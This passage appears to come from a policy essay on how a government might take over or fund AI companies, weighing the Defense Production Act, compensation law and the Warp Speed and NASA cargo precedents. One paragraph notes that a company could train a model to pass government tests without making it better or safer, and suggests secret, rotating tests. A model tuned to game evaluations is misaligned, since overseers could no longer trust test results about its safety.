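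Ackerman thinks the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without payment. But Warp Speed used this 1950 law to give urgent orders priority, which is a much smaller power than confiscation. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

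Congress could pass a new law to take over an AI company and pay its owners, but it could not make the researchers stay. A government can take over a steel mill and keep producing steel with the same equipment. An AI company's models and chips would also keep working for a while, but they would quickly lose value if the people who knew how to improve them left.

A takeover would have an advantage over a new laboratory because the government would begin with working models and the computers to run them. It would also end the race between the companies taken over. The wider race could continue, depending on what China did and whether departing researchers founded new firms.

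### Public money and private builders

NASA's commercial cargo program and Warp Speed are the closest precedents for paying companies to build AI to public requirements. Laye wants the government to copy Warp Speed by setting definitions and tests, coordinating computing power, providing security and funding a few ambitious projects. He was certain that this would produce the AI researcher described in the forecasting exercise within a year. Warp Speed does not justify that confidence, because its companies had a clear test to pass.

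The tests would be the weak point. A cargo delivery is hard to fake, but an AI company could train a model to do well on the government's tests without making it much better or safer in ordinary use. The government would need to keep some tests secret and change them often, which would require experts who could keep up with the companies.

The government would also have less bargaining power than NASA had with SpaceX and Orbital, which needed a large customer to make their spacecraft worthwhile. The leading AI companies already compete for private customers. Public payments would matter more for work that has few private buyers, such as proving that a model's safeguards resist attack or building secure systems for government use. The government could pay several firms for such work and stop funding those that failed, as NASA did with Rocketplane Kistler.

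The relationship between government and companies has changed greatly since the cargo program, in which NASA gave companies money and advice to develop spacecraft. In the Genesis Mission, companies are lending the government models and computing power for its scientists to use in research.
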